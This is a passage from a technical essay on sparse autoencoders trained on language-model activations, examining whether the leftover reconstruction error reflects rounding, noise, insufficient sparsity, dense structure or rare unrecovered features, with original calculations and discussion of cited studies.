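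Using total variance also has a drawback, because one very large direction can dominate it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction holds 99.9% of the activation's variance. The SAEs had a total FVU of 0.0004 but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

This matters less for the SAEs discussed here. Delisle and Tan found that removing the largest direction typically raises the FVU of the public Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 SAEs by only about 2 to 5%. But they measured how accurately the SAEs reconstruct the activation, which does not show how evenly the residual's variance is spread over the coordinates. The simplest solution would be to report the predictable share of total variance next to the average R².

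### The same regressions on medical text

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) come closest to a replication in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Google's public SAEs for that layer, which were trained on much broader text. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance.

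They then fitted the same two regressions, one for the error vector and one for its squared length. Both were less predictable for the medical SAEs, and the nonlinear FVU was higher. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that narrower training captures most of the linear structure and leaves a smaller, more purely nonlinear residual. They report these comparisons in plots, without exact values.

Their conclusion does not quite follow. By their definition, the nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error was larger, even though the total error was smaller. This is easier to explain if missing features contribute to both the predictable and nonlinear parts of the error than if the nonlinear error is a fixed remainder that SAEs cannot learn. Along directions where the missing share q falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the predictable fraction of the residual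 falls by the same amount, while the nonlinear FVU rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Learning more of the missing features could therefore lower the R² of the error vector and raise the nonlinear FVU, as O'Neill and colleagues observed.

They raised the target number of active columns from 20 to about 650 as the SAEs got wider, so their experiment cannot test whether the nonlinear FVU stays constant with width at fixed sparsity. The evidence that it stays constant still comes from two middle layers of the Gemma 2 models.

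## Is the leftover error noise?

Apart from tiny hardware effects, a language model always produces the same activation h from the same text, so the text determines the vector e in h = Ax + e. People might still reasonably call e noise if it were rounding error, if it had no effect on later layers, or if it were structure no closer to the dictionary's columns than a random vector would be.

Each possibility implies a different result. If e is rounding error, it should shrink when the model runs at higher numerical precision. If later layers don't use e, removing it should leave the output unchanged. If e has structure that only looks random, it should be as hard to reconstruct as real noise, but removing it could still change the output. Unless a source is named, the numerical results in this section are original calculations, with d = 3,584 and k = 60 as before.

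### Rounding error is too small

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Rounding to this format changes a number by at most 0.4%, so the error has at most about 0.0015% of the number's energy (its square). The activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is a running sum to which 21 layers have each added two outputs. If all 42 additions rounded every entry by the maximum amount, in unrelated directions, the total error would have about 0.06% of the activation's energy. If the errors all pointed the same way, the total would be 2.7%. Engels and colleagues fitted an error floor of 18.6% of the variance for this layer.

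Rounding inside the layers adds to this, and a large constant part of the activation would raise the share of the variance that rounding accounts for. But to raise that share from 0.06% to 18.6%, the constant part would need to hold more than 99% of the energy. Running the same text in 32-bit precision and measuring how far the activations move would test this directly. If rounding caused the floor, they would move by about 43% of their length, which is implausible because models give nearly the same predictions at either precision.

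### How much noise can a sparse code absorb?

An SAE can reconstruct part of a random vector. As before, sixty columns chosen in advance capture k/d, or 1.7%, of the energy of white noise (noise that is equally strong in every direction). An encoder captures more because it chooses columns based on the noise and can pick those that happen to point towards it.

For random columns, the amount is easy to estimate. The inner product of a column with a noise vector of length 1 has a variance of 1/d. Among 16,384 columns, the 60 largest inner products in absolute value have an average square of about 10.3/d, so their squares sum to S = 0.17. The best reconstruction doesn't absorb quite that much, because columns that all lean towards the same vector overlap slightly. If the coefficients are proportional to the inner products, the best scaling absorbs

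S/(1 + S)

which is 15%. With a million columns, S is 0.30 and the reconstruction absorbs 23%.

A better dictionary or a better search could absorb more, but only up to a limit. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, proved that for white Gaussian noise, any dictionary of m columns and any choice of k of them leave

FVU ≥ (1 − k/d) · (k/d)^(k/(d − k)) · J^(−2/(d − k))

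where J is the number of ways to choose k columns out of m.

The proof treats a sparse code as a compressed description of the noise. The description lists the columns the code uses, which takes at most log₂ J bits, and gives their coefficients to some precision. By rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, any description with R bits leaves at least a fraction 2^(−2R/d) of the noise's energy. Subtracting the part of this error that comes from rounding the coefficients gives the error of the sparse code itself, and a suitable choice of precision gives the bound. Choosing 60 columns out of 16,384 conveys at most 568 bits, and out of a million at most 928 bits, which is very little information about 3,584 random numbers.

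| Columns in the dictionary | Absorbed by 60 fixed columns | Absorbed by the 60 best-matching random columns | Upper limit for any dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.7% | 15% | 27% |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 1.7% | 23% | 36% |

Most SAEs allow only nonnegative coefficients, which lowers the figures for random columns by one or two percentage points. Training on noise would probably not raise those figures much. In simulations with one or two active columns, Fletcher and colleagues found that dictionaries with carefully spaced columns absorbed only slightly more noise than random ones.

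Pure noise therefore strictly has no error floor, but its FVU falls extremely slowly. Between these two widths, the FVU falls roughly as m^(−0.025) for random columns, and the lower bound falls as m^(−0.034). The bound implies that absorbing half the noise with 60 active columns would take at least 1.3 billion columns, and absorbing 90% would take at least about 4 × 10²⁹.

Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, show that the bound is tight when the dictionary grows exponentially with d. Their method picks one column at a time, each time approximating the remaining error. If the dictionary covers all directions evenly, each pick multiplies the squared error by about m^(−2/d), so k picks multiply it by about m^(−2k/d). They conclude that every signal is sparse if the dictionary is exponentially large. They also note that this problem has no true code, and that a good dictionary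 should offer several codes with similar errors. So if an SAE reconstructs noise, we can learn nothing about features from its choice of columns.

### Noise in an activation that also contains features

The estimates above assume that all 60 columns are available for the noise, but a real activation also contains features that need columns. Suppose that 60 equally strong features hold 80% of the activation's energy and white noise holds 20%. Out of a million random columns, the one that best matches the noise absorbs about 0.7% of the noise, or 0.14% of the activation's energy. A column for one of the features absorbs about 1.3% of the activation's energy, nine times as much, so a good encoder will use its columns for features.

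Fletcher and colleagues derive the point at which this changes. For large random dictionaries, the best sparse approximation goes from using the wrong columns to using the right ones when the ratio of signal energy to noise energy passes roughly

(m/k)^(2k/d) − 1

The proof covers only one active column. If the formula also holds for 60 active columns, the critical ratio is 0.21 for a dictionary of 16,384 columns and 0.39 for one of a million. The ratio in the example is 4, far above both. Once the approximation uses the right columns, it absorbs a fraction k/d of the noise, regardless of the dictionary's width.

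Noise mixed with strong features would therefore produce an almost constant error floor. To explain the floor of 0.186 for Gemma 2 9B, white noise would have to make up about 18.9% of the activation's variance. The shape of the scaling curve cannot rule this out. The fit without a floor does not rule out noise either, because its slow term has an exponent of 0.02, close to the estimate for an SAE that uses all its columns to fit noise.

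### The Gaussian-data control

Gao and colleagues tested the noise explanation by training SAEs on artificial Gaussian data. The error fell with the SAE's width m as m^(−0.04), compared with about m^(−0.26) for activations from GPT-2 small. Both datasets had 768 dimensions, so the difference in exponents shows that GPT-2's activations contain a great deal of structure that white noise lacks.

The SAEs in this control had 32 active columns in 768 dimensions. With these values, the estimate for random columns gives an exponent of about 0.05 between 2,048 and 65,536 columns. This is close to the measured exponent, which suggests that training on noise gained little over choosing the columns at random.

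The exponent of 0.04 does not apply directly to larger models. The ratio k/d is 4.2% in the control and 1.7% for Gemma 2 9B with 60 active columns, so noise in Gemma's activations should have an exponent of about 0.025 or less. OpenAI has not published d for GPT-4, so we can't make the same conversion there. Gao and colleagues found that at a fixed k, larger language models have a worse width exponent. Noise would have this effect because k/d falls as models grow, but a larger number of features would have it too.

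Gao and colleagues suggest that less structured components of the activation have shallower scaling curves, and white noise is only the extreme case. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Noise with the same uneven variance would effectively occupy fewer dimensions, so SAEs would reconstruct it more easily than white noise. Some of the gap between 0.04 and 0.26 could come from this unevenness alone. A Gaussian control with the same covariance as GPT-2's activations would show how much.

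### Does the residual affect the output?

Later layers do not ignore the residual, since replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction worsens the model's predictions. Even with the largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, this replacement raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same increase in loss scores 98.2% on a common measure that compares it with the increase from setting the activation to zero. The score is this high only because zeroing the activation does so much damage.

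Adding any vector as long as the residual to the activation might disrupt the model, so disruption alone does not prove that the residual carries information. As Engels and colleagues report, Gurnee (2024) found that SAE reconstructions increase the loss more than random perturbations of the same length as the SAE error. On GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the model's output distribution roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much. Scaling the activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect, so the direction of the error was responsible.

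This result depends on how the random vectors are drawn. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) and by Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that the gap disappears if the random perturbation points along the difference between two real activations.

A simple example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose activations vary in only a quarter of the dimensions, and later layers respond only to those. A random vector drawn evenly from all directions then has, on average, three quarters of its energy in dimensions that have no effect. For small perturbations, the change in the output distribution grows with the squared length of the perturbation, so an error confined to the active quarter would cause four times as much change on average as a random vector of the same length. This would be true even if the error were Gaussian noise within that quarter.

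Gurnee's result is therefore strong evidence that the residual is not white noise, but weak evidence that it contains features. The later result doesn't show that the residual lacks features either. The difference between two real activations contains every feature active in only one of them, and an error made of missing features could easily be about as harmful as that difference. A more informative baseline would be Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the residual. If the actual residual did more damage than those vectors, it would have to contain something beyond its covariance that affects the model.

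Several other results suggest that the residual affects the output. Engels and colleagues separated the error into two parts, and both harmed predictions roughly in proportion to their size, although each could still contain some directions that don't affect later layers.

When only the SAE's width varies, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law on GPT-2 small between reconstruction error and the extra loss it causes. If the error floor came from a component irrelevant to the model's predictions, the extra loss should approach zero while the reconstruction error was still well above zero. Under a power law, the extra loss reaches zero only when the error does. But the SAEs they tested had not reached the floor, so applying the power law there is an extrapolation.

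Residuals of the same length can also differ in how much damage they do. At the same reconstruction error and sparsity, TopK SAEs increase the loss less than several other designs do on GPT-2 small and, with less certainty, on GPT-4. The difference was larger in Vompa's experiments on Qwen3-4B, where matching pursuit did less than half the damage of a one-pass encoder at nearly the same FVU. If all residuals were noise with the same covariance, those of equal length would do about equal damage.

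### Structure that looks random to the dictionary

The remaining possibility is that the residual affects the network's computation but looks random when expressed in terms of the dictionary. Some existing measurements limit what such a residual could be like.

White noise of fixed strength in 3,584 dimensions has almost the same energy on every token, with a standard deviation of only 2.4% of the mean, so it would add a nearly constant amount to each token's error. The variation between tokens, which Engels and colleagues could predict well from the activation, would have to come from something else. The error could still contain such noise, but then no token's error could be much smaller than that constant amount. Researchers could check this with any trained SAE by looking at the tokens it reconstructs best.

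Gao and colleagues report that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and suspect that later activations contain more features. Noise of fixed strength would not depend on a token's position, so at least some of the residual must grow with the context, as one would expect of information that the network accumulates over the passage.

Engels and colleagues also trained second-stage SAEs on the two parts of the error, and these SAEs had FVUs of 0.54 and 0.59. If they were about as wide and sparse as the original SAE, with 16,384 columns and 60 active, no dictionary could have achieved an FVU below 0.73 on white noise. In that case, both parts must have some structure, but it could be as simple as uneven variance. For example, Gaussian noise spread evenly over about 900 of the 3,584 dimensions would give an FVU of 0.59 with randomly chosen columns in that subspace.

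So rounding error and white noise are poor explanations for the residual as a whole, and the residual affects later layers. It could still be mostly structure that looks random relative to the SAE's dictionary, though a different dictionary might represent the same vector with a few columns. This apparent randomness would not tell us where the residual comes from, since both noise folding from many weak features and a few strong features without columns of their own could produce it.

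## Is the leftover error caused by activations that are not sparse enough?

An SAE with 60 active columns leaves some error if 60 features are not enough to make up the activation. There may be more than 60 clearly active features. The coefficients may instead shrink gradually, with no cutoff between active and inactive features. Or part of the activation may be dense, filling so many dimensions on every token that no small set of columns can represent it. These three cases can leave the same residual at 60 active columns, but the residual should change differently in each case as L0 rises. Calculations without a named source are original.

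The case of too many active features is the easiest to check. If K equally strong, nearly perpendicular features are active, an SAE with the right dictionary that keeps k of them leaves a fraction 1 − k/K of the energy unexplained. The floor of 0.186 that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B at k = 60 would then imply K ≈ 74, so it should vanish at an L0 of 74. The number of active features surely varies between tokens, so the drop would be more gradual, but very little error should remain at an L0 of 120.

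### Coefficients that shrink slowly

Suppose that on each token the j-th largest coefficient is j^(−r), and that the order of the features changes from token to token, so the SAE's offset cannot absorb the small ones. For nearly perpendicular directions, the energy of a sum of features is close to the sum of the squared coefficients. (For random directions in 3,584 dimensions, overlaps typically change it by about 2% or less.) An SAE that finds the k largest coefficients exactly then leaves the share

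Σ_{j>k} j^(−2r) / Σ_j j^(−2r)

where both sums stop at j = n, the number of features. For r above 1/2, an integral approximates the numerator well:

(k^(1−2r) − n^(1−2r)) / (2r − 1)

When k is far below n, the omitted energy therefore falls roughly as k^(1−2r). The second term still matters when r is close to 1/2. At r = 0.6, k = 60 and a million features, it lowers the numerator by 14%, and the energy falls a little faster with k than k^(1−2r).

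The table gives the omitted share for a million features. Its last row is the error floor from the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4.

| | k = 60 | k = 120 | k = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| r = 0.75 | 9.8% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| r = 0.68 | 18.3% | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| r = 0.6 | 35.7% | 30.4% | 25.7% |
| 74 equally strong features | 18.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted floor, GPT-4 | 18.9% | 17.8% | 16.8% |

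So slow decay can easily produce a floor of the right size. With r = 0.68 the 60th coefficient is only 6% of the largest, which doesn't sound like much to lose, but the 999,940 features below it hold 18% of the energy. (The tail term in the stability theorem for roughly sparse codes is useless here, since it comes to 17 times the length of the whole code even before its constant.)

Increasing the number of active columns k from 60 to 240 removes 40% of the omitted energy for r = 0.68, but only 11% of the GPT-4 floor. No power law in the table gives both a floor near 19% and such a slow decline.

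A mixture fits better. If 84.5% of the activation's energy is in features with r = 0.85 and the other 15.5% stays in the residual at every k, the mixture reproduces the GPT-4 floor at both ends of the table. Slowly shrinking coefficients then account for 3.3 of the 18.9 percentage points at k = 60, a bit under a fifth. Other mixtures would also fit, and both floors are extrapolations to dictionaries nobody has trained. The constant part could also be a uniform background of features too weak to be included at any realistic L0.

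### Sweeps over L0 on open models

Total FVU is easier to measure than a floor, and it falls faster. On Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs with 32k columns had an FVU of 0.319 with 32 active columns and 0.237 with about 100. A power law chosen to match the first value (r ≈ 0.64) predicts 0.23 for the second. I would not put much weight on this close match, because the two SAEs have different designs and, with only 32k columns, some of the error comes from features that have no column. That part of the error is unrelated to sparsity, and total FVU includes it, whereas the floor is meant to exclude it.

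Several suites now vary L0 systematically. *SAEBench* (2025) covers L0 from 20 to 1,000 at three widths (4k, 16k and 65k) on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, because many of its evaluation scores correlate strongly with sparsity. On the same layer, *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) compares a single SAE trained to work at every level up to 128 active columns with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128. The single SAE reconstructs at least as well as the separate ones at each level.

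Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear FVU also fell as L0 rose in the public SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released with *Gemma Scope*, although it was roughly constant across widths. They show this in contour plots and do not give a rate.

A shortage of active columns would explain both trends, since a wider dictionary doesn't raise a limit of 60 on how many can be active. But every explanation predicts that the error falls somewhat as L0 rises, even if the error is white noise. By the earlier estimate for random columns, 60 extra columns chosen from 16,384 would absorb about 15% of white noise in 3,584 dimensions. So we can't use the fall in the nonlinear FVU to tell the causes apart without knowing its rate.

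In the same data, as L0 rises, the direction of the residual becomes harder to predict from the activation, but its length becomes easier. Under Engels and colleagues' interpretation, this means that introduced error and missing sparse features each make up a larger share of the residual, and the dense component makes up a smaller one. This is weak evidence against a dense component that does not depend on k, and it relies on their doubtful assumption that the introduced error is entirely unpredictable.

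### Evidence for dense structure

Trained SAEs contain columns that are active far too often to count as sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a column dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They ask whether training creates dense columns or the activations require them.

In one experiment, researchers took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense columns from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense columns. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary columns, the new SAE learned dense columns again. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 columns, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense columns. If dense columns were a side effect of training, they should have appeared even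 after their subspace was removed.

Most of the densest columns come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each sign of the same quantity. Sun and colleagues found that some pairs track the position in a sentence or paragraph, while others track the uncertainty of the model's next prediction. They also found dense columns at the last layer that promote words starting with a particular letter. One pair mostly reconstructs the direction in which the activations vary most.

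Another group, in the middle layers, seems to represent the current topic. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these directions and had another language model judge which of the pair's two topics the resulting text was closer to. The judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same document, and 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. They suggest that such a direction may act as a register whose meaning depends on the context, although they can't rule out that it represents a general property that is hard to describe. They explain fewer than half of the dense columns overall, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

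All of this concerns dense structure that the SAE did learn. That structure is in the reconstruction, so it can't be the residual, but it does use up active columns. Layer 25 has about 105 dense columns, since its 21 dense letter columns are 20% of the total. Each dense column is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they take up at least ten active columns on an average token. Earlier layers have fewer dense columns.

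A dense component stays out of the dictionary only if its energy is spread over many directions. In the mixture fitted to GPT-4's floor, the 60th feature holds about 0.04% of the activation's energy. A dense direction with more energy than that would be a better use of a dictionary column than the 60th feature. For a dense component to leave 15.5% of the energy in the residual, it must therefore be spread over roughly 400 dimensions or more. The position and uncertainty directions that Sun and colleagues describe are too few to account for the floor, although they make it more plausible that there is other dense structure with less energy in each direction.

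The natural remedy is to give dense structure a separate path. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank side channel, which would pass a limited number of directions through a linear map with no sparsity constraint. Sun and colleagues also want SAEs to reserve capacity for dense subspaces, and they object to recent training penalties that suppress dense columns. Such penalties would presumably push real structure into the residual. Neither paper trains an SAE with a separate dense path. Engels and colleagues also mention existing methods for learning a dictionary when the data are a sparse sum plus a dense signal, and hope that someone will apply them to language models.

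Anyone who tries this will need a careful baseline. If the dense component needs 400 dimensions, a channel that wide would capture at least 11% of the residual's variance in a 3,584-dimensional model even if the residual were white noise. The channel's directions would not identify features either. Sun and colleagues note that dense columns may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions, because any other basis for that subspace reconstructs equally well.

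### What a larger L0 does to the features

Allowing the SAE more active columns would shrink the residual, but it would also affect which features the SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that these features can be wrong when L0, the number of active columns, is either too low or too high.

The argument for too low an L0 is short. Take perpendicular features and an SAE with exactly the right dictionary, and tilt the column for feature i slightly towards feature j, from aᵢ to

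(aᵢ + εaⱼ) / √(1 + ε²)

Tilting column i toward feature j by a small amount ε lowers the squared error by about 2εxᵢxⱼ on tokens where the SAE uses column i but has to leave out an active feature j. On all other tokens, the tilt raises the error by at most order ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for TopK SAEs with no offset whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder.

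Their experiments show the effect even when L0 is only slightly too low. They used five features in 20 dimensions, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. They started one SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When feature 0 tended to occur with the other features, the dictionary columns for those features picked up a positive component of feature 0, and when it tended to occur without them, the columns picked up a negative component. Uncorrelated features did not mix.

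The proof implies positive mixing for any two features that ever occur together, because both strengths in 2εxᵢxⱼ are positive, but the experiments also show negative and zero mixing. The offset probably explains the difference. If it supplies a constant amount bⱼ of feature j, the error falls by 2εxᵢ(xⱼ − bⱼ) on tokens where column j is off. For the best bⱼ, the average reduction is proportional to the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ on those tokens, which can be positive, negative or zero.

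In a toy model with 50 features, an SAE with an L0 of 11, the average number of active features, recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, some columns mixed features but many were still correct, while an L0 of 5 damaged every column. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended up correct, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong columns.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. If many columns contain part of the same feature, they should be more similar to one another. In the toy model, the average absolute cosine similarity between columns was lowest at the correct L0. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 columns on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and classifiers that use only a few SAE columns worked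 best at about the same L0. Most public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100.

On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity has a long, shallow minimum, so they recommend it for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong rather than for picking the best one. They also report that its agreement with the classifiers gets worse at high L0. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with nearly random directions score close to trained ones on several evaluations, so the classifier scores are imperfect evidence too.

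The synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso slightly complicates the case against low L0. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 on data with 34 features active on average. The Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features but got worse at low L0, apparently because of dead columns, which better training might fix. These SAEs also had poor reconstruction despite their good features, and *SAEBench* reports the same combination for language models.

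A "correct" L0 exists only if features are clearly on or off. If coefficients shrink slowly instead, every practical L0 leaves out some active features, so the incentive to mix weakens as the omitted coefficients get smaller but never disappears. That would look much like the long, shallow minimum on Gemma, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750 some columns fire too often while others still fire too rarely.

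### How much of the floor can this explain?

Mixing also affects the estimate that slow decay explains about a fifth of GPT-4's floor. That estimate assumed the SAE leaves all the omitted energy in the residual. But mixed columns can reconstruct part of that energy, and in the 50-feature toy model at an L0 of 5 they cut the error by 44% compared with the correct dictionary. If mixing helps more at small k, it flattens the curve and makes slow decay look less important than it is.

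Slow decay could explain anything from a fifth of the floor to all of it, depending on how much of the omitted energy blending hides, which nobody has measured for a language model. A power law with r = 0.61 and no dense component matches the GPT-4 floor at k = 60 if blending hides 44% of the omitted energy, and at k = 240 if it hides 28%.

If blending tailored to small k helped a lot, SAEs trained only for 32 active columns should beat the SAE trained for several sparsity levels at once, whose dictionary also has to work at 128. They did not on Gemma-2-2B, which is some indirect evidence against very strong tailoring, though the shared dictionary may contain blends that help at every level. A more direct test would be to take an SAE trained at an L0 of 240, keep only its 60 largest coefficients on each token and refit them, and compare the error with that of an SAE trained at 60. The gap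 would give a rough estimate of how much error blending hides.

If the GPT-4 fit is even roughly right, we can rule out the simplest version of the explanation, that too many clearly active features are the main cause. The fit still has an error floor of 17% at an L0 of 200, which is close to the L0 that *Sparse but Wrong* favours for much smaller models. If the activations were made of 74 equally strong features, no error would remain at that L0.

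## Does the leftover error hold features that cannot be recovered?

An SAE can fail to recover a feature for several unrelated reasons. The activation may have too few dimensions to distinguish all the possible sparse codes. The feature may be too weak to stand out from the noise on a single token. Or it may be so rare that the SAE never learns a column for it, even though it would be easy to detect if its direction were known. These features should not all be called unrecoverable, because more training data would help with rarity but not with a shortage of dimensions.

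Numerical results without a named source are original calculations, with d = 3,584, k = 60 and n = 2²⁰ (about a million features) unless stated otherwise.

### Are there enough dimensions?

Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, proved that every stable method needs a number of dimensions of at least order k log(n/k). For the sizes used here this expression is about 590, well below 3,584. "Stable" means that for some fixed factor C and every code x, sparse or not,

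‖x̂ − x‖₁ ≤ C · ‖x − xₖ‖₁

where xₖ again keeps only the k largest coefficients. If only k features are active, the right side is zero and the method must recover the code exactly.

The proof counts how many codes fit into activation space. Start with a large set of codes that each have k features at strength 1, chosen so that the absolute differences between any two codes sum to at least k. Around each code, place a ball of slightly altered codes, in which the changes sum to at most k/(3 + 2C). If two balls contained codes with the same activation, the decoder would have to return an answer close to both centres, and the centres are too far apart for that. So the balls cannot overlap in activation space. They all fit inside the image of one ball that is 4 + 2C times as wide, which has (4 + 2C)^d times the volume of a small one, so the set has at most (4 + 2C)^d codes. Since a set of about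 (n/4k)^(k/2) such codes exists,

d ≥ k · log(n/4k) / (2 log(4 + 2C))

With C = 2, this requires only 121 dimensions. At d = 3,584, the formula rules out recovery only above about 3,400 active features, which barely improves on the obvious requirement of one dimension per active feature. Increasing the total number of features would have little effect. Even the simpler expression k log(n/k) stays below 3,584 until n reaches about 5 × 10²⁷.

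The bound holds for every decoder, because the argument does not depend on how the decoder works. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) notes that it applies even to decoders with unlimited computing power. Do Ba and colleagues also extend it to the case where the dictionary is drawn at random and the decoder needs to succeed on each code only three times out of four.

The bound depends on the stability requirement, which must hold even for the worst possible small coefficients. If the small coefficients are random, order k dimensions can be enough to identify the k strong features. Listing the k largest coefficients with their positions also takes only order k numbers, but a list is not a sum of feature directions. Vompa adds that a small error in a stored position would replace one feature with a completely different one.

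The number of dimensions can become a constraint when more accuracy is required. According to *(1+eps)-approximate Sparse Recovery* (2011), a method needs order k/ε² dimensions to return a code with k active features whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best k-feature code. For ε = 0.1 this is 6,000 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, which is already more than Gemma 2 9B has. The requirement matters only if the true code has small coefficients beyond its k largest, because otherwise the best k-feature code has no error.

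Sixty active features is also well below the limit of about 316 for ℓ1 minimisation with a known, random-looking dictionary, but close to the limit of about 70 for a one-step readout. Shi and colleagues point out that bounds which seem to conflict often assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors.

A shortage of dimensions also does not necessarily produce a residual. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with two features in opposite directions, at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. Only their difference, 0.2, appears in the activation. The SAE returns 0.2 for one feature and 0 for the other, which reconstructs the activation exactly even though the coefficient error is 1.13. Ambiguity between two codes for the same activation can therefore add to the leftover error only indirectly, for instance by causing a one-pass encoder to find neither.

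### Is the feature strong enough to detect?

Suppose that 60 features of strength 1 hold 80% of the activation's energy and white noise holds the other 20%. The noise in each coordinate then has a standard deviation σ of 0.065. Even if a decoder removes the contributions of all the other features perfectly, the readings of the inactive features still contain this noise, and the largest of a million such readings is about

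σ√(2 log n) = 0.34

A feature weaker than about a third of the typical strength is hard to tell apart from false readings on a single token. A feature needs a strength of about 0.47 for its reading to exceed this level 98% of the time.

A one-step readout does much worse, because cross-talk raises the standard deviation of each reading to 0.145 and the threshold to 0.76. Decoding all the features together could reveal features less than half as strong as those a one-step readout can detect. But Wainwright showed, as described by Do Ba and colleagues, that with Gaussian dictionaries and noise, active features need a strength of at least order σ√log(n/k) in the notation used here, whatever the decoder.

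This threshold, like the LASSO penalty, hardly depends on the number of candidate features, unless the surrounding text rules out nearly all of them. Narrowing the candidates to 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.24.

This all assumes that the 20% is noise. It could instead consist of about 130 more features, each at a strength of 0.34. The activation would then contain 190 active features and no noise, and ℓ1 minimisation with the true dictionary could recover all of them exactly. An SAE with 60 active columns would leave most of these weak features in the residual, even though a better decoder that could use more columns would find them. Exact recovery works down to a strength of about 0.24. Below that, 20% of the energy requires so many weak features that the total number of active features exceeds 316, and exact recovery fails.

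The threshold also applies only to a single token. Anyone who knows which tokens contain a feature can average their activations and subtract the overall average, so that unrelated features and noise mostly cancel. If the other contributions point in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true direction reaches 0.95 after

N = 675 / s²

occurrences, where s is the feature's strength. A feature with a strength of 0.2 needs about 17,000 occurrences, which is easy to collect for a common feature. More data can therefore reveal the direction of a feature that nobody could detect on any one token.

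### Is the feature common enough to learn?

SAE training uses no labels, and it gives a column to a feature only if that lowers the average reconstruction error. A column devoted to one feature lowers the error by roughly the feature's frequency times its squared strength, so a weak but common feature can get a column while a strong but rare one does not.

Real concepts show this dependence on frequency. Engels and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that SAEs learn chemical elements, cities, animals and foods predictably according to how often each one occurs. In three dictionaries trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, a concept had an even chance of getting its own column when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live columns. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live columns. The largest dictionary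 had 34 million columns, only about 12 million of them live, and it had columns for about 60% of London's boroughs. The model could list all of the boroughs, so it could represent the ones the dictionary missed.

A concept without its own column may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, columns for "large city but not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. Counting the concepts without their own columns therefore overestimates how much information is in the residual.

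Even a wide SAE needs enough examples of a rare feature to learn a column for it. If each feature must occur a fixed number of times before the SAE learns it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. This is consistent with experiments by Koriagin and colleagues on Llama-3.1 8B, where SAEs with 16k and 128k columns both needed about 1,200 different activations per column to come close to their best results.

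To check whether rare features could explain the whole error of the Gemma 2 9B SAEs, suppose that all n features are equally strong when active, and that an SAE with m columns perfectly reconstructs the m most common ones and misses the rest. Under Zipf's law, where the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i, the SAE misses roughly log(n/m)/log n of the energy. The table also includes a slightly steeper law with infinitely many features. Both laws match the fitted FVU at 2²⁰ columns.

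| Columns | FVU from the fit to Gemma 2 9B | Zipf's law, 60 million features | Frequency proportional to i^(−1.105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.444 | 0.340 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.331 | 0.273 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.220 |

Zipf's law predicts a much faster improvement with width than the SAEs show. The steeper law comes within 0.03 of the measured FVU at every width, which is close for such a crude model, but it levels off too slowly. At 17 million columns it predicts an FVU of 0.164, while the fit with an error floor predicts 0.200, so measuring the FVU of a well-trained SAE of that size could distinguish the two. Dead columns would make the real curve flatter than the model predicts, so if a dictionary has many of them, error from missing features could be mistaken for a floor.

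### Does failing to recover features mean that they were unrecoverable?

In the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered almost all of the feature directions, while the other three designs recovered almost none, even though every SAE had the right number of columns and the right L0. Chance does not explain TopK's result, because the best of 3,200 random columns would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with a given feature, and recovery required 0.8.

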